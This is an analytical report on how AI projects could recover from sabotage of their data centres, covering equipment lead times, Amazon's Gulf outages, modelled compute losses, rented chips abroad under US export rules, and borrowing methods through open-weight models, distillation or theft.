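If an attacker has only switched off a project's machines, the operators can restart them within hours or days. If the attack has wrecked the equipment that powers them, repairs may take a year or more. In that time, purchases of new chips start to make up the loss. A project that lost 90% of its compute could return to its old level in about eight months if its stock grew as fast as worldwide chip sales and the attack did not hit its suppliers.

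### Machines that are off, compromised or broken

After a simple shutdown, operators restore power and cooling, start the machines and test them before resuming training. Much of this is routine, because data centres also lose power by accident.

Compromised machines take longer, because staff have to clean them first. If staff can clean and test 1,000 machines a day, a cluster with 100,000 chips in 12,500 machines would take 12.5 days. More staff or better tools would shorten this, since no new hardware has to be made. The work is much slower if the intruder may have altered the firmware, the low-level software stored inside components, because reinstalling the operating system doesn't change it. Staff would then have to check or rewrite the firmware on each component and discard any part they couldn't verify.

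When equipment is broken, the site stays shut until the last essential part arrives. One failed transformer, the device that lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid, can idle thousands of undamaged chips. The owner could move those chips, but only if it has another building with enough spare power and cooling.

### Waiting for transformers and chips

Some of the longest waits are for electrical equipment. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives averages from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025. pv magazine (2026) cites analysts at the consultancy PwC, and Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* covers the same market. Giga Energy, a supplier, gives a figure for the smaller transformers that data centre projects typically need.

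| Equipment | Waiting time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-capacity transformers | Up to 4 years | pv magazine |
| Transformers that connect power stations to the grid | 144 weeks on average | Power Magazine |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average | Power Magazine |
| Power transformers | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | Rystad Energy |
| Switchgear, which controls and cuts off the current | 44 weeks on average | Power Magazine |
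| Ground-level transformers for data centres | 40 weeks or more | Giga Energy |

Patrick Tarver, a broker, told Power Magazine that there was no shortage, but even he said a standard substation transformer would take 12 to 14 months to deliver after the customer approved the drawings. He has an interest in denying a shortage, because he adds 12–15% to the factory price for his services.

These waits apply to a customer who joins the back of the queue, and a large AI company may have quicker options. It could use a spare transformer, take one from a site it is still building, or buy one that another customer no longer wants. The US government could also use the Defense Production Act to put one buyer ahead of others, though the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warns that this could misfire. These shortcuts work best after an attack on a single site, because several damaged sites would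 compete for the same spares. The figures also leave out cooling. Pumps, chillers and pipes must work before the chips can run, so a quick transformer delivery does not guarantee a short outage.

How soon a victim of sabotage can replace its chips depends mainly on whose orders manufacturers fill first. The bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor), according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. While such bottlenecks last, manufacturers cannot quickly make more chips, so any extra chips for the victim must come from other buyers' orders.

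Replacing lost chips need not take up a large share of world production. Suppose a company owns 5% of the world's AI chips and loses 90% of them, so that it needs replacements equal to 4.5% of the world's stock. If that stock doubles every nine months, it grows by about 26% in three months, and the replacements would take up roughly a sixth of one quarter's sales. A government that controlled the manufacturers could probably arrange that, but if a rival's government controlled them, the company might get nothing.

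A project that loses whole buildings has to build new ones. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that an average American data centre takes two years from approval to first operation. Among the fastest projects, the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 16 months after construction began, and the Anthropic–Amazon site in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts of capacity within 18 months. A project with other sites already under construction would get some of its new capacity sooner.

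### A $20,000 attack on a $2 billion data centre

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI, claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The details are redacted, as Perrigo noted in the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, so outsiders cannot check whether the attack is a hack at all, which part it breaks, or whether the estimate allows for spare parts.

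The Harrises visited a large company's data centre with former members of US special forces and interviewed officials and operators. They heard of an attempt to disable one component at another site that would have closed the whole facility for months if it had succeeded. This account is second-hand, and they name neither the company nor the component.

The claimed duration is plausible, since destroying switchgear or a ground-level transformer at a site with no spare could easily cause a 40-week wait. The Harrises add that many essential parts come mostly or only from China and that some are on back order for several years. They expect China would hold back replacements if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. An American attacker could not expect to withhold transformers from a Chinese victim in the same way, although it might be able to withhold chips.

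A single $2 billion site is also a small part of a leading company's compute. Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Losing such a site would idle assets worth less than 1% of that year's investment. An attacker would have to succeed at dozens of sites to affect most of a large company's compute. The attacks would cost a trivial amount at $20,000 each, but the attacker would need access to every site and would have to finish before the defenders learned from the first attack.

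### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 are a better-documented case, although the damage was physical. Amazon first reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, drones hit the Bahrain site again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April.

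At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the United Arab Emirates to take several months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services there (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). It was still replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update on restoring services "in the coming months".

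Amazon also could not recover data that customers had kept only at the lost sites. It divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept separate enough that one zone can survive if another fails. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and was more than the company had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). An AI project that kept every checkpoint in one region could lose them all the same way.

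Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. Haranas quotes Amazon as saying most had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, so the supply of machines elsewhere mattered more to them than the speed of repairs. A frontier training run would be harder to move because it needs either a large block of chips in one place or a method of training across several sites.

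War slowed these repairs because staff were working in places that drones had already hit more than once. The work may also have been less urgent because Amazon could serve customers from other regions. A hack that destroyed a few transformers would not also bring down walls and flood server rooms. The Gulf outages are therefore closer to a worst case for cyber sabotage than to a typical one.

### A model of destroyed compute

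A 2026 model, *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, estimates how much time a country would lose if an attacker destroyed its AI chips or the factories that make them. It starts with a target, the amount of *effective compute* needed to train AI that outperforms the best human researchers or reaches superintelligence. Effective compute rises with better methods as well as more chips. If researchers find a way to get the same result with half the computation, a country's effective compute doubles.

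The model combines a forecast of global compute with data on countries' shares and the sizes of their data centres. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States has partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access. The model also links algorithmic progress to compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The delay is how much later a country reaches the target after an attack than it would have without one.

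| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | 50–90% of installed compute | Little delay, because new chips soon outweigh the loss |
| Supply chain only | The main chip and packaging factories | At its peak, a delay nearly ten times as long, but much less effect once powerful models exist |
| Both | Installed compute and factories | Not much longer at its peak, but the attack stays effective later in the race |
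| Continuous | Factories, 90% of installed compute, and 90% of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

In the model, attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence delay it by at most three years, because by then a country already has most of the chips it needs and its AI systems are improving methods so quickly that chips matter less. The author concludes that a state determined to continue would eventually succeed, even though the stronger attacks involve several dozen targets.

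A victim can reduce the loss further by pooling its compute. In the model, the government gives the leading company 90% of all surviving and future compute, and the company uses it only for research. Suppose that before the attack this company owned 20% of the country's compute and used 60% of its share for research, or 12% of the national total. If the attacker destroys 80% of the country's compute, the company gets 90% of the remaining 20%, or 18% of the old total. That is 50% more than it used for research before the attack. After a 90% loss, it would still have 9% of the old total, or three quarters of its earlier research compute.

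In the model, pooling companies' compute nearly cancelled the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack on factories alone, pooling could even leave the leading company with more compute than if nobody had attacked. Pooling would be slower and less complete in reality because companies use different chips and software, their sites are far apart, and their customers would lose services they depend on.

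The model's three-year limit depends especially on two assumptions. The first is that the victim keeps paying for its planned data centres throughout. Private investors might refuse to finance buildings that a rival was bombing, and the government would then have to fund them instead. The second is about how fast AI can improve its own methods with few chips. If progress depends more on large experiments than the model assumes, destroying chips late in the race would cause a longer delay.

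### What carries over to cyberattacks

New supply and pooling help a victim however it lost its compute, so these parts of the model also apply to hacking. The model's delay estimates mostly don't apply, because it treats destroyed chips as permanently lost, while hacked chips usually work again after cleaning. If an attack took 90% of a project's compute offline for one month and all of it then came back, the project would lose no more than about a month's work.

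Similarly, bombing a chip factory could stop its output for years. Hackers who shut down its computers would delay deliveries only until staff restored the systems, unless the hackers also damaged the machinery. Cyber sabotage of the supply chain is therefore unlikely to cause the longest delays in the model.

Hacking has one possible advantage over missiles, which have to reach dozens of defended sites. An intruder who found a weakness in widely used software might disable many of those sites at once. Abecassis's argument about varied chips and separate operators is a reason to doubt that such an attack would reach nearly everything, but it applies less well to a country that has already pooled its compute under one administrator.

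Pooling is also riskier after a hack than after a missile strike. The intruder might already have access to the machines taken from other companies, so the leading project would have to inspect them before connecting them to its own. That could delay pooling by days or weeks, whereas in the model it happens in the same month as the attack.

To imitate continuous destruction by hacking, an attacker would need to keep breaking into new machines as they arrived, and it is unclear how often such attacks could succeed. One successful attack on compute alone should usually delay a project by less than the model's one to five years, unless it broke hard-to-replace equipment at most of the project's sites.

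### How new chips make up the loss

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. Suppose a project's whole stock grows at the same rate, and call its size just before an attack 1. After *t* months without an attack, the stock would be:

undisturbed stock = 2^(t/9)

If the attack destroys 90% of the original stock but leaves new deliveries alone, the project is always 0.9 short of that amount:

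stock after the attack = 2^(t/9) − 0.9

The project regains its old level when 2^(t/9) reaches 1.9, which takes about 8.3 months. Without the attack, it would have had almost twice as much computing power by then. The *lag* in the table measures this gap as the time since an undisturbed project would have had the same stock.

| Months after the attack | Undisturbed stock | Actual stock | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
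| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 30 months |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 16 months |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8 months |
| 18 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3 months |
| 27 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 1.5 months |

The lag shrinks because the lost chips become a smaller share of the stock the project would have owned without the attack. That share falls from 90% on the day of the attack to 22.5% after 18 months.

The project would not have to wait thirty months for its next model. A training run depends on the total computation performed, and later months contribute far more than early ones. Counting from the attack, the project would reach any given total at most about five months later than it would have without the attack. This assumes that it can use all its chips for the work that matters. A model that needs one very large cluster might take longer.

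This example depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI found some signs that sales growth was slowing further, though they were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before the next generation of Nvidia chips. The estimate also covers worldwide sales, and a single project may grow faster or slower than the market. Recovering the old level takes about 93% of the doubling time, however long that is. A project whose stock doubled every 24 months would need 22 months to recover, and after 18 months it would still be more than two years behind.

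### Restricted supply and a single large site

The assumption that new supply continues may not hold for a rival that depends on imported chips, because export controls could cut its deliveries just when it needs replacements. The next table keeps the nine-month doubling and the initial 90% loss but changes what happens to new chips.

| New chips after the attack | Old level returns after | Lag at month 18 |
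|---|---|---|
| All arrive | 8 months | 3 months |
| Half arrive | 13 months | 12 months |
| One in ten arrives | 30 months | 30 months |
| None arrive | Never | 48 months and growing |

If half the chips arrive, the project will always have less than half the computing power it would otherwise have had, so it stays at least nine months behind. If only one in ten arrives, it stays 30 months behind. Its stock still doubles every nine months, so even permanently losing 90% of new supply does not freeze its computing power. Only a complete cut-off does that, and the project could still improve its methods on the chips it had left.

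A government that controls chip exports can prolong the damage from a cyberattack by blocking sales of replacement chips. It gains much less if the attack leaves the chips intact, since the victim only has to clean the infected systems. Export controls would also slow the rival without any hacking, so only the additional loss should be attributed to sabotage. A cut-off is unlikely to be complete, because China makes some AI chips itself and obtains others through smuggling.

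Such a rival may also have less to gain from pooling chips after an attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese company can nearly match the American leaders. If China has already done this, it will have fewer chips sitting idle or doing less important work that it could transfer.

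Concentrating a project's compute at a few sites also makes it easier for an attacker to reach most of it in one operation, and the leading projects are becoming more concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is faster than chip sales have grown. The leading projects still have many other sites, but a smaller project might not.

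Suppose a project keeps 90% of its compute at one site and plans to install all its new chips there. An attack destroys the site's power transformers, and replacing them takes 12 months. New chips keep arriving, but the project has nowhere to plug them in, so it runs on a tenth of its original compute for the whole year. In that year, it does as much computing as it could have done in 1.2 months at its original capacity. If it had kept growing undisturbed, it would have done nearly 20 months' worth.

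When the power returns, the project can use its surviving chips together with those delivered during the year-long outage, so its installed compute no longer lags. The project cannot recover the lost year of computing, but that loss matters less as its stock of chips grows. It could also shorten the outage by moving its chips to a second building or renting machines. Keeping spare electrical transformers would cost far less than leaving the site's chips idle for a year.

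## Can a sabotaged project rent computing power abroad?

A project whose own machines are disabled can continue some of its work on rented ones if it has a clean copy of its weights, code and data. Within a few weeks it could probably rent enough chips for experiments and for running its models, but not for its largest training run. Chinese companies already rely heavily on rented chips abroad, but a US rule of November 2026 limits how many they can use.

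### Moving to rented machines

If the project's files have survived, it can move them fairly quickly. It needs its training data as well as a checkpoint. A dataset of 20 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, takes up 80 terabytes at about four bytes per token. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second would take about 18 hours. Video is much bulkier, and 10 petabytes would take three months at the same speed. A project that trains on video would need a faster connection or a second copy kept near the machines it might rent.

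The rented chips also have to run the project's software. Many cloud providers offer Nvidia chips, so a project that already trains on Nvidia chips might need only a few days of adjustments. A project that trains on Huawei's chips, or on a cloud company's in-house chips, would first have to adapt and test its code.

Experiments are the easiest work to move. Researchers test many ideas on small models, and these tests can run in separate buildings because they do not depend on one another. The work of running a finished model is also easy to divide, since each copy needs only a small group of chips. If AI systems do much of a project's research, renting enough chips to run them would keep that research going too.

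The largest training runs are much harder to move because their chips exchange results at every step, or about every 20 seconds in Meta's tests. At two bytes per parameter, one set of updates for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes. Sending it between two rented sites at 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes, or 80 times as long as the step itself. Distance is not the obstacle, since training depends far less on location than answering users' questions does, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings.

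If the sites exchanged updates once every 500 steps, the transfers would add only 16% to the training time. Engineers have methods for training this way, but the model may learn less from each step. A project that had never used these methods would also have to test them during an emergency.

### Chinese companies' use of rented chips

Chinese companies turned to renting because US export controls kept them from buying the best chips. In guidance on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs those controls, told exporters to keep seeking licences before supplying advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Those companies could still rent chips owned by someone else. The controls covered moving chips but generally not using them over a network, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*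 (2026).

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China may be renting computing power equivalent to 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That would increase the computing power available to China by about 60%.

Much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia. The New York Times found that at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand belonged to companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers (Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). The customers include ByteDance and Alibaba. One supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese firms. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

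In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale, a British company, had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent was to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). If each chip is at least as powerful as the slightly older B200, the deal gives Tencent the computing power of at least about 14,000 H100s.

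Chinese companies use rented chips for some of their most important training. Overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to a report from The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more between major releases if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

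Doubling the interval would halve Moonshot's pace but not freeze it. The forecast comes from insiders, and American companies were also making distillation (training one model on another's answers) harder at the time. Moonshot's experience still shows that some projects depend heavily on machines rented abroad, so sabotage at home would miss much of their compute. On IAPS's figures, China would keep about three eighths of its compute if an attacker shut down every data centre in China but left the rented ones abroad alone.

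### The rule of November 2026

The United States closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

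The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that BIS uses, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). KIberblick converts this into about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Tencent's deal in Indonesia is therefore at least 18 times the threshold. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, and it also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips.

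Under the rule, data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop serving them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters are in the United States.

The rule had immediate effects. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers cannot make enough chips to meet demand, according to sources cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

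A Chinese project could still legally rent up to 750 H100s at each of many separate sites, which would be useful for experiments. But it could not combine them for one training run, because networking the sites would probably make them count as a single data centre. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to move training back to China and run their finished models overseas.

Enforcement is another weak point. An existing provider that ignores the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which may not worry a company that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the agency's claims about earlier rentals are open to legal challenge. Data centres have to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, but a Chinese company might still hide behind a foreign one.

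### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clear authority over the rental of computing power. According to Senator McCormick's office (2025), the department could, for example, require a licence before a Chinese firm rented a cluster of controlled chips in another country.

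The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The Senate had not voted on its own version by the end of July, according to Freshfields, and in mid-November Tang reported only the House's approval. If the bill becomes law, BIS would have to write regulations before anything was banned.

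The two versions also differ in scope. The Senate version covers companies that rent bare machines and install their own software. IAPS warns that it would leave out managed services, in which the provider runs the training software for the customer, so a Chinese company could train the same model by buying a managed service instead. The House version is broader and might cover access to finished American models.

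Another bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, is much weaker. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

None of these measures targets American, European or Japanese projects. If such a project lost its machines to sabotage, its recovery would depend mainly on how many chips it could find.

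### How much could a project rent within weeks?

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips a new customer could rent at short notice, so we have to estimate it from data-centre capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14, and Latin America has about 2. That makes about 31 gigawatts outside the United States and China.

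Most of this capacity probably serves ordinary computing, and existing customers already use most of the AI chips. The estimate is therefore:

rentable power = 31 GW × share with AI chips × share the project can obtain within four weeks

The two shares are assumptions. The table's comparison site is the Anthropic–Amazon site in Indiana, which has 751 megawatts for 471,000 processors, or 1.6 kilowatts each. These processors are counted as equal to H100s.

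| Case | Share with AI chips | Share obtainable | Rentable power | H100-equivalents | Compared with the Indiana site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 1% | 31 MW | 19,000 | 4% |
| Middle | 20% | 3% | 186 MW | 117,000 | 25% |
| High | 30% | 5% | 465 MW | 292,000 | 62% |

The high case is hard to believe because one project would have to rent, within four weeks, over two fifths of the compute that the whole Chinese industry reportedly rents. Even the middle case would require generous payments to other customers or pressure from a friendly government. In the middle case, a leading company with four sites the size of the one in Indiana could replace only about 6% of its total compute.

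A smaller project with 100,000 H100s could in theory replace all of them by renting abroad. But the rented chips would be spread over many sites, so the project would still struggle to continue its largest training run. If each site offered as much computing power as Tencent's deal in Indonesia, the project would need seven sites to match its old cluster.

The November rule sets a much lower limit for a Chinese project without a licence. If all 85 large data centres in the four Southeast Asian countries each rented the project 750 H100s, it would have about 64,000, or 14% of the Indiana site's compute. That estimate is optimistic, because a site's Chinese customers appear to share the allowance, and some of the 85 may have no suitable chips.

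Whether renting is worthwhile depends on how long the project's own machines will be down. If staff need two weeks to clean them, rented chips that become available after four weeks are no help. But suppose the machines will be down for 40 weeks, until a power transformer arrives. If the project rents the equivalent of a quarter of its lost compute from week 4 and can use all of it productively, it does nine weeks' worth of work in the remaining 36 weeks. This reduces its loss from 40 weeks to 31.

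### Can the attacker follow the project abroad?

A rented site may have the same weaknesses as the one the project has just left, for example if the intruder used a flaw in common software or in Nvidia's equipment. The project might also carry over altered code or stolen passwords that let the intruder back in. It can reduce this danger by starting from an offline copy and issuing new passwords, but this takes some of the time that renting was supposed to save. On the other hand, the new site has different administrators and accounts, so the attacker usually has to break in again.

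An American attacker could sabotage a Chinese project's own data centres and refuse licences for rented replacements, so it may not need to attack the data centres abroad. The refusal could last for years and would not harm other customers. China has no similar control over the foreign companies that might rent Nvidia chips to an American project.

The project also needs the consent of the country that hosts the machines. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule, and may penalize them with measures such as import restrictions and tighter controls on chip sales. A government that wants American chips for its own companies might therefore turn a Chinese project away. An American project has less reason to fear a refusal, but Brookings warns that host governments could use their hold over foreign data centres as leverage in a crisis.

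If the host country does accept the project, attacking it becomes riskier. A hack that shut down the Indonesian site Tencent plans to use would affect Indonesia, the British company that leases out the chips, and any other customers there. Americans could lose money too, since Faisal reports that American banks, funds and pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centres in the region. The attacker would risk drawing several other countries into the dispute, some of which might be its allies.

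Such consequences did not deter Iran from striking Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Brookings notes that Iranian state media justified the attack in Bahrain by saying the site supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran was responding to an American military operation, so it had less to lose than a state sabotaging a competitor in peacetime. A cyberattack can also hit a narrower target than a drone strike can. If an intruder corrupted only one customer's training run, the other customers might suffer no harm, and the host government might never learn of the attack.

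## Can lost or missing algorithmic ideas be brought in from outside?

A project with working machines, its own or rented, can still be behind in its methods. A follower can usually bring in missing methods within months, because ideas leak and anyone can download models that are only a few months behind the best. A leader has much less to borrow. Even for a follower, borrowing restarts progress but may not close the gap, because its rivals can use most of the same ideas.

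### Why knowledge survives an attack

Many of an AI company's methods also exist outside the company, in published papers, in the memories of former staff and in models that other people have downloaded. No attacker could find and delete all of these copies. A company that lost all its files would probably miss its records of failed experiments most, since researchers seldom publish failures, and it might have to repeat some of those experiments.

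Outsiders can rebuild a method while knowing far less about it than the staff who developed it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Once a company has shown that an approach works, its rivals can put their effort into copying it. The original staff should be able to rebuild their method faster than outsiders could, because they know more about it.

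Ideas also travel when researchers talk to friends at other companies or change jobs. Hiring tends to favour rich companies. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Leading companies also read their followers' papers. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers much more than leaders. A project whose machines had been down for months might even lose staff to competitors.

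### Downloading a replacement model

A project that has lost its weights can replace them most quickly with an open-weight model. Epoch AI measured how far these models trailed the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the strongest open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

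The lag in hacking ability is similar or slightly longer. The UK's AI institute put it at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

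These lags limit how far an attack can set a project back. A project that lost every copy of its own models could still download one about as good as the best released model from four to six months earlier. A leading project could fall back further, because companies don't always release their strongest models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so the true lag may be longer.

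A downloaded model usually doesn't come with all the data and code used to produce it. The project could run and adapt the model immediately, but it would still have to work out how to train a better one.

The supply of new open-weight models is also uncertain. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, so an attack that stopped those companies would stop their new releases, though people could keep using the models they had already downloaded. Companies also change their minds about releasing weights. By April 2026 Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases, and Meta reportedly planned to keep its next models closed, at least at first.

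### Distillation and theft

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gives a follower some of the abilities of a closed model. The new model is weaker than the one it learned from, especially if it is small. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

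Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

Epoch AI's reasoning was about companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute, but it also applies to a project that has lost 90% of its machines. If distillation cut the project's compute needs to a third, the remaining machines could do the work of about 30% of the original ones. That is a large gain, but the project would still be short of about 70% of its original capacity.

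The owner of the stronger model can also make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or reserving its best models for selected customers. American developers have good reason to do this. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts told Osmonbekov that distillation was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

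Stealing a model's weights would save more time than stealing the methods used to train it. A company that learned all of a rival's methods would still need a new training run, which might take three months. With stolen weights, it could run the rival's model as soon as it had the chips and software. Wildeford and Delaney argue that model theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry could not keep up. The thief would fall behind again when the rival finished its next model, so it would have to keep stealing or learn to make its own improvements.

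### How fast do methods improve?

Algorithmic progress makes it cheaper each year to reach a given level of AI ability, but researchers disagree widely about how much cheaper. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and some estimates fall outside that range.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they count different things. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* keeps data and model size fixed, which leaves out any gain from better data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for the main phase of training halved every 8.4 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data and later phases of training. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×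 per Year* tracks the least compute anyone has used to match an earlier model's ability.

The last column of the table converts each yearly figure into the change over a six-month halt, by taking its square root.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needs per year | Fall over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
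| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 1.4 to 2.4 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80% range: 2 to 50) | 3.2 times (1.4 to 7.1) |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7.7 times |

The catch-up estimate is the most relevant to a halted follower, which wants to reach a level that others have already reached, but it is also among the least certain. Researchers find the rate by fitting a line through the models that used the least compute at each level of ability, and Epoch AI warns that such lines are often fitted to only a handful of models. The method has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year.

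### What a borrowed method recovers

Suppose two equal projects start training in month 0, and each needs 12 months to finish with its current method. An attack immediately stops one of them for six months. Just as it restarts, somebody publishes a method that halves the compute needed. A gain of that size every six months amounts to a fourfold improvement per year, which is well within the range of the estimates. For simplicity, assume that a project can switch methods mid-run, after which each month of training achieves what two did before.

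| Who uses the new method | Sabotaged project finishes | Rival finishes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 18 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Only the sabotaged project | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| Both, from month 6 | Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Both, but the sabotaged project only from month 8 | Month 13 | Month 9 | 4 months |

If only the sabotaged project uses the method, it recovers all six months. If both use it, the sabotaged project still finishes on its original date, but its rival finishes three months earlier. The rival's lead shrinks from six months to three, but both projects now do twice as much work per month, so the rival is still ahead by the same amount of work.

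The last row includes time for testing. Suppose the method appears in month 4 and needs two months of small experiments before anyone can rely on it. The rival can run these while the sabotaged project's machines are down. The sabotaged project can't start them until month 6, so it trains with the old method until month 8. By then the rival's lead, measured in months of work at the old pace, has grown from six to eight.

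The sabotaged project does better if the new method requires a fresh run. The rival could finish its old run in month 12, or start again in month 6 and also finish in month 12. Either way, the two projects would finish together, because the sabotaged project had put no work into the old method. The rival would still keep some advantage, because it could have used the six months to run experiments for later models. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments.

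### Ideas are worth less without compute

Borrowed ideas are most useful for regaining an old level of ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. But at the frontier, greater compute explained 80–90% of performance. Improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

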